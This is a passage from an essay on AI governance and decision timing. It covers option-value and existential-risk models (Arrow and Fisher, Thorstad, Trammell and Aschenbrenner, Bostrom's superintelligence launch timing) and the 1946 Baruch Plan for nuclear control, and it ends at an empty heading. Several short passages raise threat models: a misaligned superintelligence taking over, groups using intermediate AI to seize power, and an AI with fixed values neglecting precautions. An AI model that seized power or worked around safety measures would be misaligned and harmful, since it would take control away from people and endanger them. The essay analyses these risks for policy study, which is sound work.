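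Regulators have had more trouble when scientists discovered a new way for something to cause harm, as with CFCs and the ozone layer, or when the danger depended on how people used a technology. They have also struggled with loosely defined fields, where one name covers many activities, and the article puts AI in this last group. A ban on "AI" might catch harmless software and miss a dangerous system that its makers describe as something else. To avoid this, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas would regulate what AI systems can do. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of his book on global AI governance, he is sceptical of banning particular techniques, because they have good and bad uses or do not clearly correspond to identifiable harms.

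### Leaving it to superintelligent AI

Some people who expect AI to surpass human intelligence soon think the wait for wiser decision-makers could now be a few years instead of generations. They argue that alignment is the only problem worth working on today, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and nothing else would matter, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems.

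*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how little a dominant country could intervene in others, for instance through surveillance, while still keeping the world stable. It suggests that if a US national AI project succeeded, people could leave this question to superintelligent systems. Other countries might reasonably want an answer before the project succeeded.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it makes sense to defer to aligned AI on many problems. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, so later advice could be far better than today's. But human institutions would not speed up nearly as much. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had needed to decide within a day, they would probably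 have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

They describe several situations in which people cannot safely wait. In the simplest, the danger arrives before the superintelligence that could help. A group inside a government or an AI company might use systems of intermediate ability to seize power. A later superintelligence would not help the victims, because it would belong to that group.

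Early decisions can also set precedents. Governments are already developing norms and laws on autonomous weapons, and these may affect how many armed drones countries build later. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last agreement of similar importance had stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so a clause in a new agreement that seemed unimportant to its drafters could still apply when companies begin large-scale asteroid mining.

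Time lags are another reason to start early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and faster computers would not necessarily make governments agree much sooner. Officials need time to learn the subject and to decide which AI advice they trust. Different leaders will use superintelligence in very different ways, and voters and company boards may be unable to quickly replace those in office when it arrives. Some people will also lose influence they have now. Machine-learning researchers, for example, could collectively refuse to work for a reckless company, but this threat will mean little once AI can do their jobs.

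All of this assumes that rapid progress of this kind is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not this century and quite possible within a decade, but they admit that it may never happen. They argue that much of the preparation is cheap, and compare it to buying home insurance before seeing smoke. This is persuasive for research and training, but less so for a treaty that restricts a whole industry, because such a treaty would be costly if the rapid progress never came.

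People also can't leave it to an aligned AI to decide what it should be aligned with. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a system instructed to respect the US Constitution and obey the president should do if the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Someone has to answer that before the system is in use. If its makers leave the answer vague, its training will still determine what the system does.

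### A bargain before anyone knows the winner

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. They borrow the phrase "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Neither the United States nor China can be certain of winning a race to superintelligence, so they could agree now that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has won, it will no longer have a reason to agree to this.

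Suppose the weaker side has a 20 percent chance of winning and the winner will control everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this side would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. Both options give it 20 percent on average, so the preference comes from risk aversion, which here means that a country values the first part of the total more than the last.

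A simple way to represent this is to value a share at its square root. A guaranteed 20 percent is then worth 0.45, and a 20 percent chance of everything is worth 0.20. The weaker side would accept any guaranteed share above 4 percent, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.20. The stronger side, with an 80 percent chance of winning, would accept anything above 64 percent. Any deal that gives the weaker side between 4 and 36 percent is therefore better for both than racing.

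The two sides can still reach a deal even if both are somewhat overconfident. If each believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 36 percent, and both demands can be met. A deal becomes impossible only when both put their chances above about 71 percent, since each then demands more than half.

Risk aversion is plausible if the prize is wealth. A fifth of an economy many times larger than today's would make a country extremely rich, and the other four-fifths might add little to its people's lives. But governments also compete for power over one another, and a country with 20 percent might feel at the mercy of one with 80. If a small share is worth very little and dominance is worth a lot, the result reverses. For example, if the value of a share is its square, the weaker side would want at least 45 percent and the stronger at least 89 percent, so no division would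 satisfy both.

Enforcement is the harder problem, because the winner could refuse to hand over the loser's share. Suppose both sides have the square-root preferences and agree to split everything 20 to 80, and each intends to keep the deal but doubts that the other will. By the same arithmetic, the weaker side should sign only if it sees at least a 31 percent chance that its rival would honour the deal after winning. The stronger side needs that chance to be about 47 percent, because it will probably win anyway and so has less to gain from insurance. A side that plans to cheat loses nothing by signing, so a signature is weak evidence that a side will keep the deal.

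MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is "very challenging". They hope that AI will help, perhaps by letting countries build automated armies that verifiably cannot break a treaty. But if that technology arrives only with superintelligence, it may come after the winner is known, when the bargain no longer appeals to the side that would have to give something up. The parties would need a guarantee that works earlier, such as each controlling chips or data centres that the other needs.

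The same reasoning is more promising within a single country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could use AI to take control, those people will have more reason to resist restrictions. But the country already has courts, legislatures and armed forces to enforce a rule, and legislators can strengthen it before anyone is powerful enough to ignore it.

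### Four decisions

The case for deferral is much stronger for some decisions than for others. It depends on whether the choice will still be open when people are better able to make it, and on who suffers in the meantime.

A ban on creating pathogens that could cause a catastrophic pandemic is one decision to make now. A release could happen before any superintelligent adviser exists, and future moral discoveries are very unlikely to show that creating such a pathogen was a good idea. Even people who disagree about the value of a long future can agree to prevent billions of painful deaths. The ban would mostly restrict scientific research, over which governments already have some control through funding. It could also block dangerous experiments that may teach scientists something useful for vaccines, so governments should be able to revise the list of forbidden work. MacAskill and Moorhouse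 note that all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons but find an agreement very hard to verify and enforce, which is a reason to start on verification early. Meanwhile, each country can stockpile protective equipment and build systems to detect new diseases without waiting for the others.

Decisions about space settlement are worth keeping open, because nobody needs to decide today how to divide the stars and later generations could do it far better. But a star system may be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrives first might keep it indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send missions beyond the solar system without broad consent, at least for a time. Such a rule might be easy to pass while hardly anyone has an interest in opposing it. Rules about asteroids and other resources closer to home are more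 pressing, because a country or company could use those resources to turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance. Governments could agree on limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches, say, 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

The moral status of AI systems is a harder case. Nobody knows what it would take for a machine to be conscious, so a final ruling now would be little better than a guess. Wrongly denying AI systems moral status could cause vast numbers of beings to suffer, while wrongly granting them full political rights could let whichever systems copied themselves fastest decide elections. But companies already have commercial reasons to make some systems seem to have feelings and to train others to deny having any, and the longer an industry depends on owning such systems, the harder it will be to change their status. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) therefore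 uses Collingridge's dilemma to argue that governments should build the capacity to deal with AI sentience before anyone proves that it exists.

The sensible course is to leave the ultimate question open while acting on a few parts of it. Governments can fund research and, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, consider minimal requirements, such as letting a system that might be sentient express a wish to leave its situation. They should wait to grant property and voting rights, which would be very hard to take away again.

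Drug discovery is the best candidate for deferral. If AI will soon find promising drugs much faster than people can, searching for them today only gets them to patients sooner. If AI would find a drug in five years, a project that finds it in three gives patients two more years of benefit, but a project that needs ten is wasted. Some of those patients would otherwise die, so stopping the search would be wrong, and the argument for shifting money elsewhere is only as strong as the forecast about AI. Slow experiments will also continue to limit drug development, so it is worth expanding clinical trial capacity now. But no treaty is needed, and a country that waits doesn't stop others from going ahead. If the forecast is wrong, the search can resume, although patients will have lost the years in between.

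## Models of when to act and when to wait

Whether to postpone a decision depends on what people expect to learn, what they will lose by waiting, and whether they will still be able to act afterwards. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of this choice. Most of the numbers in these models are invented or very uncertain, but working through the models shows which numbers affect the choice.

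### Learning before an irreversible step

Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the basic idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by considering wild land whose future value is uncertain. People who leave the land alone can still build on it if they later learn that it is worth little, but people who build first cannot restore it if they later learn that it was precious. Building can therefore be a mistake even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, because it destroys the chance to use what people learn. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result that year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

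Suppose a measure costs 10 and would prevent a disaster costing 100, and there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real. Acting now is better than never acting, which costs 20 on average. But a government could also wait until research shows whether the danger is real, in which case the chance that the measure will still be possible is *q*.

If the danger turns out not to be real, waiting causes no loss. If it is real, the loss is 10 when the government can still act and 100 when it cannot. The average loss from waiting is therefore 0.2 × (10*q* + 100(1 − *q*)), or 20 − 18*q*. This is less than the loss of 10 from acting now only if *q* is greater than about 0.56. If the window is certain to stay open, the average loss from waiting is 2, so the information is worth 8.

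The threshold for *q* rises as the danger becomes more likely. If the danger had a 50 percent chance of being real, *q* would have to exceed 0.89. Less reliable research also weakens the case for waiting. If the research detected only four out of five real dangers and never raised a false alarm, the threshold in the original example would be 0.69.

Policies can be irreversible too. The OECD mentions investment in fishing fleets, which owners cannot readily convert to another use. Similarly, a company that closes a laboratory to comply with a new rule may be unable to reassemble the team if the rule proves unnecessary. The example above treats the whole cost of 10 as sunk, or unrecoverable. If the government could recover 8 of the 10 on learning that there was no danger, acting now would cost only 3.6 on average, and waiting would be better only if *q* exceeded 0.91. If instead nobody could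 repeal the measure, and it cost society another 15 in lost benefits when there was no danger, acting now would cost 22 on average, and waiting would be better even if the window were certain to close.

How people get the information also matters. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn the land's value over time whether or not anyone built on it. AI fits this assumption only in part, because researchers may learn some things about a powerful system only by building it. If a restriction stopped the research that could show it was unnecessary, the government would never know to lift it and would never recover the 8. Limiting the largest new systems while leaving researchers free to study existing ones would avoid some of this problem.

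### Saving money for later

A philanthropist who waits can also invest the money and let it grow. Patient philanthropy is the practice of doing this so that people in the future can give away more. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning a real return of 5 percent a year would be 17,000 times as large after 200 years. In his example, better information raises a decision-maker's chance of choosing correctly from 60 to 80 percent, which makes each dollar only a third more valuable. If both figures were right, nearly all the benefit of waiting would come from the growth of the fund.

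The economist Philip Trammell has modelled when philanthropists should spend. As MacAskill describes the model, the good done at any time depends on how much they spend, how quickly additional spending becomes less useful, and how good the opportunities are. MacAskill calls the last factor influentialness.

The other two factors can greatly reduce the advantage of waiting. If a fund has to grow fourfold to do twice as much good, then a fund 17,000 times as large does only about 130 times as much. A philanthropist's costs, such as researchers' salaries, may also rise as the world gets richer. MacAskill notes that if the return on investment is one percentage point higher than economic growth, the fund's share of the world economy would grow only sevenfold in 200 years. On that measure, and with the same diminishing returns, spending now is better if today's opportunities are more than about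 2.7 times as good as those in 200 years.

The fund could also be lost to war, confiscation or dishonest trustees. A 5 percent chance of that each year would slightly more than cancel a 5 percent return.

Later opportunities may be better or worse than today's. MacAskill compares an option worth 1 today with a future option that might be worth 2 or only 0.5. If the two future values are equally likely, the future option is worth 1.25 on average, so it is better to wait. If the chance that it will be worth 2 is only 10 percent, the average is 0.65, so it is better to spend now. Waiting and spending now are equally good when that chance is one in three.

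### What a safer century is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if existential risk is high, reducing it may not be enormously important, because a civilization that escapes one catastrophe will probably soon fall to another. People who think the risk is high usually conclude that reducing it is enormously important.

Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that every century carries the same risk, *r*, of a catastrophe that ends all future value. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*(1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …), which equals *v*/*r*. If *r* is one in six, as Ord estimates, that is the value of six centuries.

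Suppose people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Multiplying this by *v*/*r* gives a benefit of *fv*, so the level of risk cancels out. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

The model also gives little reason to hurry. If the risk stays at one in six per century, the same fractional cut made next century would be worth five-sixths as much as one made this century, because humanity has a five in six chance of surviving until then.

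A time of perils greatly changes the result. If the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every later century, surviving this one is worth an expected 10,000 centuries. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth *f* × 1/6 × 10,000, or about 1,667*f* centuries. The same fractional cut next century would be worth less than *f* centuries, because almost no risk would be left to remove.

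The danger has to end fairly soon for the benefit to be this large. If the risk stayed at one in six for ten more centuries before falling, the benefit would be about 270*f*. If it stayed there for fifty centuries instead of ten, the benefit would be just over *f*, close to Thorstad's result. The risk also has to fall very far. If it fell only to one in 100 after this century, the benefit would be about 17*f*.

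Thorstad considers the time-of-perils hypothesis the most plausible reply for people who believe that risk is high, but he thinks there is good reason to doubt it. Even so, the reply does not require much confidence in the hypothesis. Someone who gave only a 1 percent chance to the one-century time of perils, and otherwise expected constant risk, would still value the cut at about 18*f*.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, argues that even a constant risk might be far lower than he assumes. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, has suggested is at least ten times too high. A lower risk raises the value of cutting it by a given number of percentage points, though not the value of cutting it by a given fraction. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about ten years at Stern's rate and about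 a century at a tenth of that rate.

Even if Thorstad is right, safety may still be well worth funding. Removing 1 percent of a one-in-six risk of extinction this century would save, on average, about 13 million of the eight billion people alive today. Thorstad argues against the claim that the benefits are astronomical, and the case for safety based on concern for living people does not depend on that claim.

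### Growth and cumulative risk

Defenders of the time of perils hypothesis need to explain why the risk would fall. Aschenbrenner offered an economic explanation in an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*. A society may be advanced enough to destroy itself before it is rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would then raise the risk at first but improve the chance of surviving in the long run. He warned that under some conditions catastrophe might still be unavoidable.

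According to Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils. But he objects that the early model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) revise the model so that technology creates the risk, which they believe answers his objection.

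Risks from technology can be divided into two kinds. State risk comes from having a technology, as with the continuing danger of nuclear war between countries with nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from developing a technology, as when an experiment might go disastrously wrong.

Faster progress reduces state risk if it shortens a dangerous stage. For example, a stage that lasts 100 years with a risk of 0.1 percent a year carries a total risk of about 9.5 percent. Doubling the speed of progress would shorten the stage to 50 years and reduce the total risk to about 4.9 percent. Stopping partway through would eventually be fatal, because the annual risk would never end.

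This works only if safety advances along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of other technology. If dangerous technology speeds up enough, they can't keep up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Much of the case for slowing AI rests on the fear that something like this is happening.

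In their main model, safety improves because people choose to give up consumption for it. Better technology increases both what society can consume and the risk it faces. A planner can lower the risk by reducing consumption, for instance by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. A poor society gives up nothing, because it badly needs the consumption. As it gets richer, additional consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so it gives up a growing share of what it could consume. The risk rises and then falls, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

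The model's result depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value, which economists represent with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, but when it is greater than 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise people keep accepting too much danger in return for more consumption.

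If γ is 1.5, a typical figure in economics, and the current risk is 0.1 percent a year, then in the model, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe of its own making. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise this by only about 0.7 percentage points, and a one-off risk of about 1.1 percent from the jump itself would cancel the gain. For a technology as potentially dangerous as AI, the risk of the transition could easily outweigh the benefit of arriving sooner.

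The effect of speed on transition risk is uncertain. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it is done, doing the experiments sooner does not change the total risk. If doing several at once makes each more dangerous, perhaps because safety researchers cannot keep up, faster progress raises the total. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business essay, transition risk can put an upper limit on that rate.

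These results are compatible with restricting dangerous technologies, because growth in the model helps largely by leading governments to regulate them strictly sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that the planner chooses the best policy, though the planner need not give much weight to the distant future. They note that other researchers think actual policy is far from optimal. They consider progress across the whole economy, so their results do not imply that speeding up AI in particular would be safe. They say that promoting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well do more good than changing the overall pace of research.

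### Growth against AI risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to use an AI that increases growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

If a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, the ratio Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present, a person with a γ of 1 should accept up to a 37 percent chance of death in return for ten times the income, and up to 63 percent for a thousand times the income. With a γ of 2, the limits are 18 and 20 percent. At that value, extra wealth adds so little to a person's well-being that no amount of it would justify a risk above 20 percent.

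The answer changes again if AI extends life. Someone who valued every year equally would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan, even if their income did not rise. Bostrom reports that the planner in Jones's model also tolerates much more risk when AI reduces mortality.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a rational person would devote substantial resources to reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and in some cases would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. They also consider an economy run by AI, where the AI's values replace the planner's. They warn that if those values became fixed before anyone realized that growth was increasing the risk, the AI might not take the necessary precautions.

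### What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that a successful superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, so delaying it would mean more deaths. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would increase average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

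But the real choice is usually between launching now and launching later, when safety research has reduced the risk. During each year of waiting, some people die who could have benefited from a launch. Bostrom's formula can be rearranged to show that the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *s*). Here *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

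If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch once the risk falls to a threshold of about 19 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore recommends waiting only eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. Faster safety work lowers the threshold. If research halves the risk each year, the threshold is about 3 percent, and the waits for the same starting risks are 2.6 and 3.9 years. If research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, and in the simplest version of the model it is best to launch immediately even at a risk of 95 percent.

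The model's results depend heavily on its assumed death rate. To give people an average of 40 years to live, Bostrom assigns everyone a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today will die later than the model assumes, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the threshold falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and the recommended wait from a starting risk of 20 percent grows from eight months to almost eleven years. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, which would shorten the wait somewhat, but not to eight months.

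Counting future generations makes a larger difference. Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Dangers other than AI account for about 40 percent of Ord's one-in-six estimate, or roughly 0.07 percent a year. If safety work again removes 10 percent of the AI risk each year, that person should wait until the AI risk falls to about 0.6 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes a little over 30 years.

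Binder (2021) made this kind of comparison in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Slow safety research can make such a gamble rational. If research removed only 1 percent of the risk each year, the threshold in the example above would rise to about 6 percent. Binder also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks. Better safety techniques might therefore encourage some developers to launch sooner, and so might not always make humanity safer.

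In many versions of Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is to build a system capable of superintelligence quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest during this pause, especially at the start, because researchers can then study the system itself. If they can test it, developers should let the results determine the launch date instead of fixing it in advance, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. This is a practical use of option value, but it requires developers who are willing to delay after a bad result.

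The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so on these assumptions they should generally prefer an earlier launch. A treatment that slowed ageing before superintelligence arrived would weaken the case for launching early, because fewer people would die during a delay.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. It might move research to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computers and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended. Or a temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

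In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Another critic predicted that people would use *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to support rapid AI development, although the paper states that it does not recommend any particular policy. In a reply beneath the paper's online version, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach overall. He regards it as one element of a more plausible view.

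### The assumptions that decide the answer

These models can seem to disagree because "waiting" means different things in them. Waiting to restrict AI lets development continue, while waiting to launch superintelligence may require governments to restrict AI now. The table lists each model's question and most important assumptions.

| Model | Question | Deciding assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow and Fisher | Should people take an irreversible step before learning more? | Whether they can still act later, and what an early mistake costs |
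| Patient philanthropy | Should donors spend or invest? | Whether the fund survives, and how good later opportunities are |
| Thorstad | How valuable is a safer century? | Whether risk soon falls to a very low level |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Does faster growth make humanity safer? | Whether risk comes from having technologies or developing them, and whether safety policy keeps up |
| Jones | How much AI risk is growth worth? | How quickly extra income loses its value, and whether AI extends life |
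| Bostrom | When should developers launch superintelligence? | Whose lives count, how many people die during a delay, and how fast safety improves |

Most of these models also have a single decision-maker. In Bostrom's model, the decision-maker can pause for a year and then launch, but when a real company pauses, a rival may launch first. The models also don't estimate *q*, the chance that a government which waits will still be able to act.

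## Nuclear arms control since 1945

Nuclear weapons provide eighty years of evidence about whether people who miss an early agreement get another chance. In 1946, when the United States had nine bombs and no other country had any, governments debated a plan to put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under international ownership. The plan failed, and nothing like it became possible again. Governments did reach much narrower agreements, but most came after the two superpowers had built tens of thousands of warheads.

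### Warnings before Hiroshima

Some of the people behind the atomic bomb expected the opportunity to control it to be short. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, argued in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. They thought only international agreements could protect anyone after that.

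Five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made the case at greater length in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that secrecy would fail because Russian physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940, and that cornering the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, was bound to have some. They also argued that even a much larger arsenal would not make the United States safe, because a rival who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. They expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years and to draw level in eight or ten. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

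They were less accurate about the weapon's power. They thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might exist in ten years, but the one dropped on Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful.

Franck and colleagues believed that mistrust was the only real obstacle to an agreement, so they worried about how the world would learn of the bomb. They thought that if the United States dropped it on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to believe that Americans wanted to abolish it. They proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. But if there was little hope of an agreement, they advised against even a demonstration, because it would start the race sooner and shorten the American lead. Whether to open talks at once or say nothing for years therefore depended on whether other governments would agree. The United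 States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later.

### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the State Department asked five consultants to work out how international control might operate. One was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected a treaty that would ban bombs but let each country run its own nuclear plants under inspection. Producing nuclear fuel involves much of the same work whether a country wants electricity or bombs. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and they expected such intrusion to cause constant friction.

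The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. If a country built or seized such a plant, that would be an unmistakable warning, and other countries would have time to respond. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

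The consultants thought the United States would give up little in the long run under the plan, because its monopoly would fade within about five to twenty years anyway. They also thought the problem was manageable, because only uranium, a scarce metal, could sustain a chain reaction. They doubted that people would ever reproduce the fusion reactions that power the sun, but the United States exploded a fusion device in 1952. This error might not have ruined the plan, since a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, but it shows how little even the best-informed people knew about the technology they were trying to regulate.

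President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to an account by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted Baruch to defend American interests, and Baruch added the threat of sanctions. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June, Baruch (1946) insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violation. He warned the commission against delay in punishing a violator: "To delay may be to die." He said that a country starting from nothing might take several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months.

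### Who would take the first risk

Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. To reassure Americans, they wrote that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point during the transition. The State Department published this reassurance, and Soviet officials had good reason to read it as a threat.

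Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with the opposite order. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he proposed a treaty to outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons. Its parties would destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any, and pass laws against violations within six. Committees would study how to prevent misuse, and the great powers would keep their veto "in any circumstances". Six weeks later, N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported his view that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that inspection could not guarantee peace.

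That would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union was doing so, under a crash programme Stalin had ordered in August 1945. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, Washington refused to surrender its bombs without adequate controls because the American army was demobilizing quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

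So each government asked the other to take the first risk. Smaller steps might have shared the risk more evenly, and both Baruch and the consultants left the schedule open to negotiation. But some steps were hard to divide. Although the United States could have destroyed three of its nine bombs to show good faith, the Soviet Union could not have revealed just a third of a secret programme.

The two sides moved closer that autumn. Holloway (2020), in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's framework. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions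 by majority vote. Kihss (1946), who covered the talks for the *New York Herald Tribune*, described the veto over punishments as the only major item still in dispute.

On 30 December the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to OSTI, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

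The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than it seemed. Punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant a major war under any voting rules, and the report also mentioned that a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence. Either side could have conceded the point without losing much. Neither did, which suggests that at least one of them did not want the rest of the agreement very much.

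### Whether agreement was ever possible

The Nuclear Museum's introduction to the consultants' report, usually called the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, describes it as an opportunity to avoid a nuclear arms race. On this reading, Baruch spoiled a generous offer. Others think the mistake came earlier. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt during the war to be open with Stalin, and doing so before Hiroshima might have made him less suspicious. However, Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project, so he knew that his allies were hiding it from him.

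Holloway is more sceptical. He says the cables show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but not that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticize the plan and offer a coherent alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. This is one participant's recollection, but it is consistent with the Soviet crash programme, which began ten months before Baruch spoke.

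The American offer may not have been wholehearted either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that support for a radical scheme can be broad but also fragile and cynical. They think a spectacularly disruptive technology and a general sense of crisis in world affairs made such proposals politically respectable. These conditions explain why governments discussed international ownership, but they do not show that anyone would have carried it out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

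The Soviet evidence favours the sceptics. If they are right, 1946 was not a missed window, because neither leader was willing to go without the bomb and so they could not have agreed. The 1946 proposal may have had almost no chance despite public attention, expert support and a ten-to-nothing vote. Appeals for urgent action often assume that a bold proposal at a dramatic moment must have had a real chance.

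Even reaching an agreement would have carried a risk, because the Authority's plants would have brought many countries within a year of a bomb. If the agreement had then collapsed in a crisis, several of them might have raced to build one at the same time.

### Why the first plan did not return

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), which looks for lessons for AI, says that the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 effectively closed the window for a central atomic authority. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had far weaker powers than the proposed authority and owned none of the world's dangerous plants.

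The test changed the politics because two governments now had arsenals to lose. The plan also became physically harder to carry out as production grew. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of the material a country had ever put into bombs, the missing 1 percent would not have been enough for a single weapon in 1946. By the early 1960s, when the United States had more than 25,000 warheads, it would have been enough for more than 250. The Soviet government acknowledged in 1955 that inspectors might be unable to find hidden weapons. The window therefore narrowed with every year of production, and leaders could not have fully reopened it by changing their minds later.

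### Narrower agreements after Cuba

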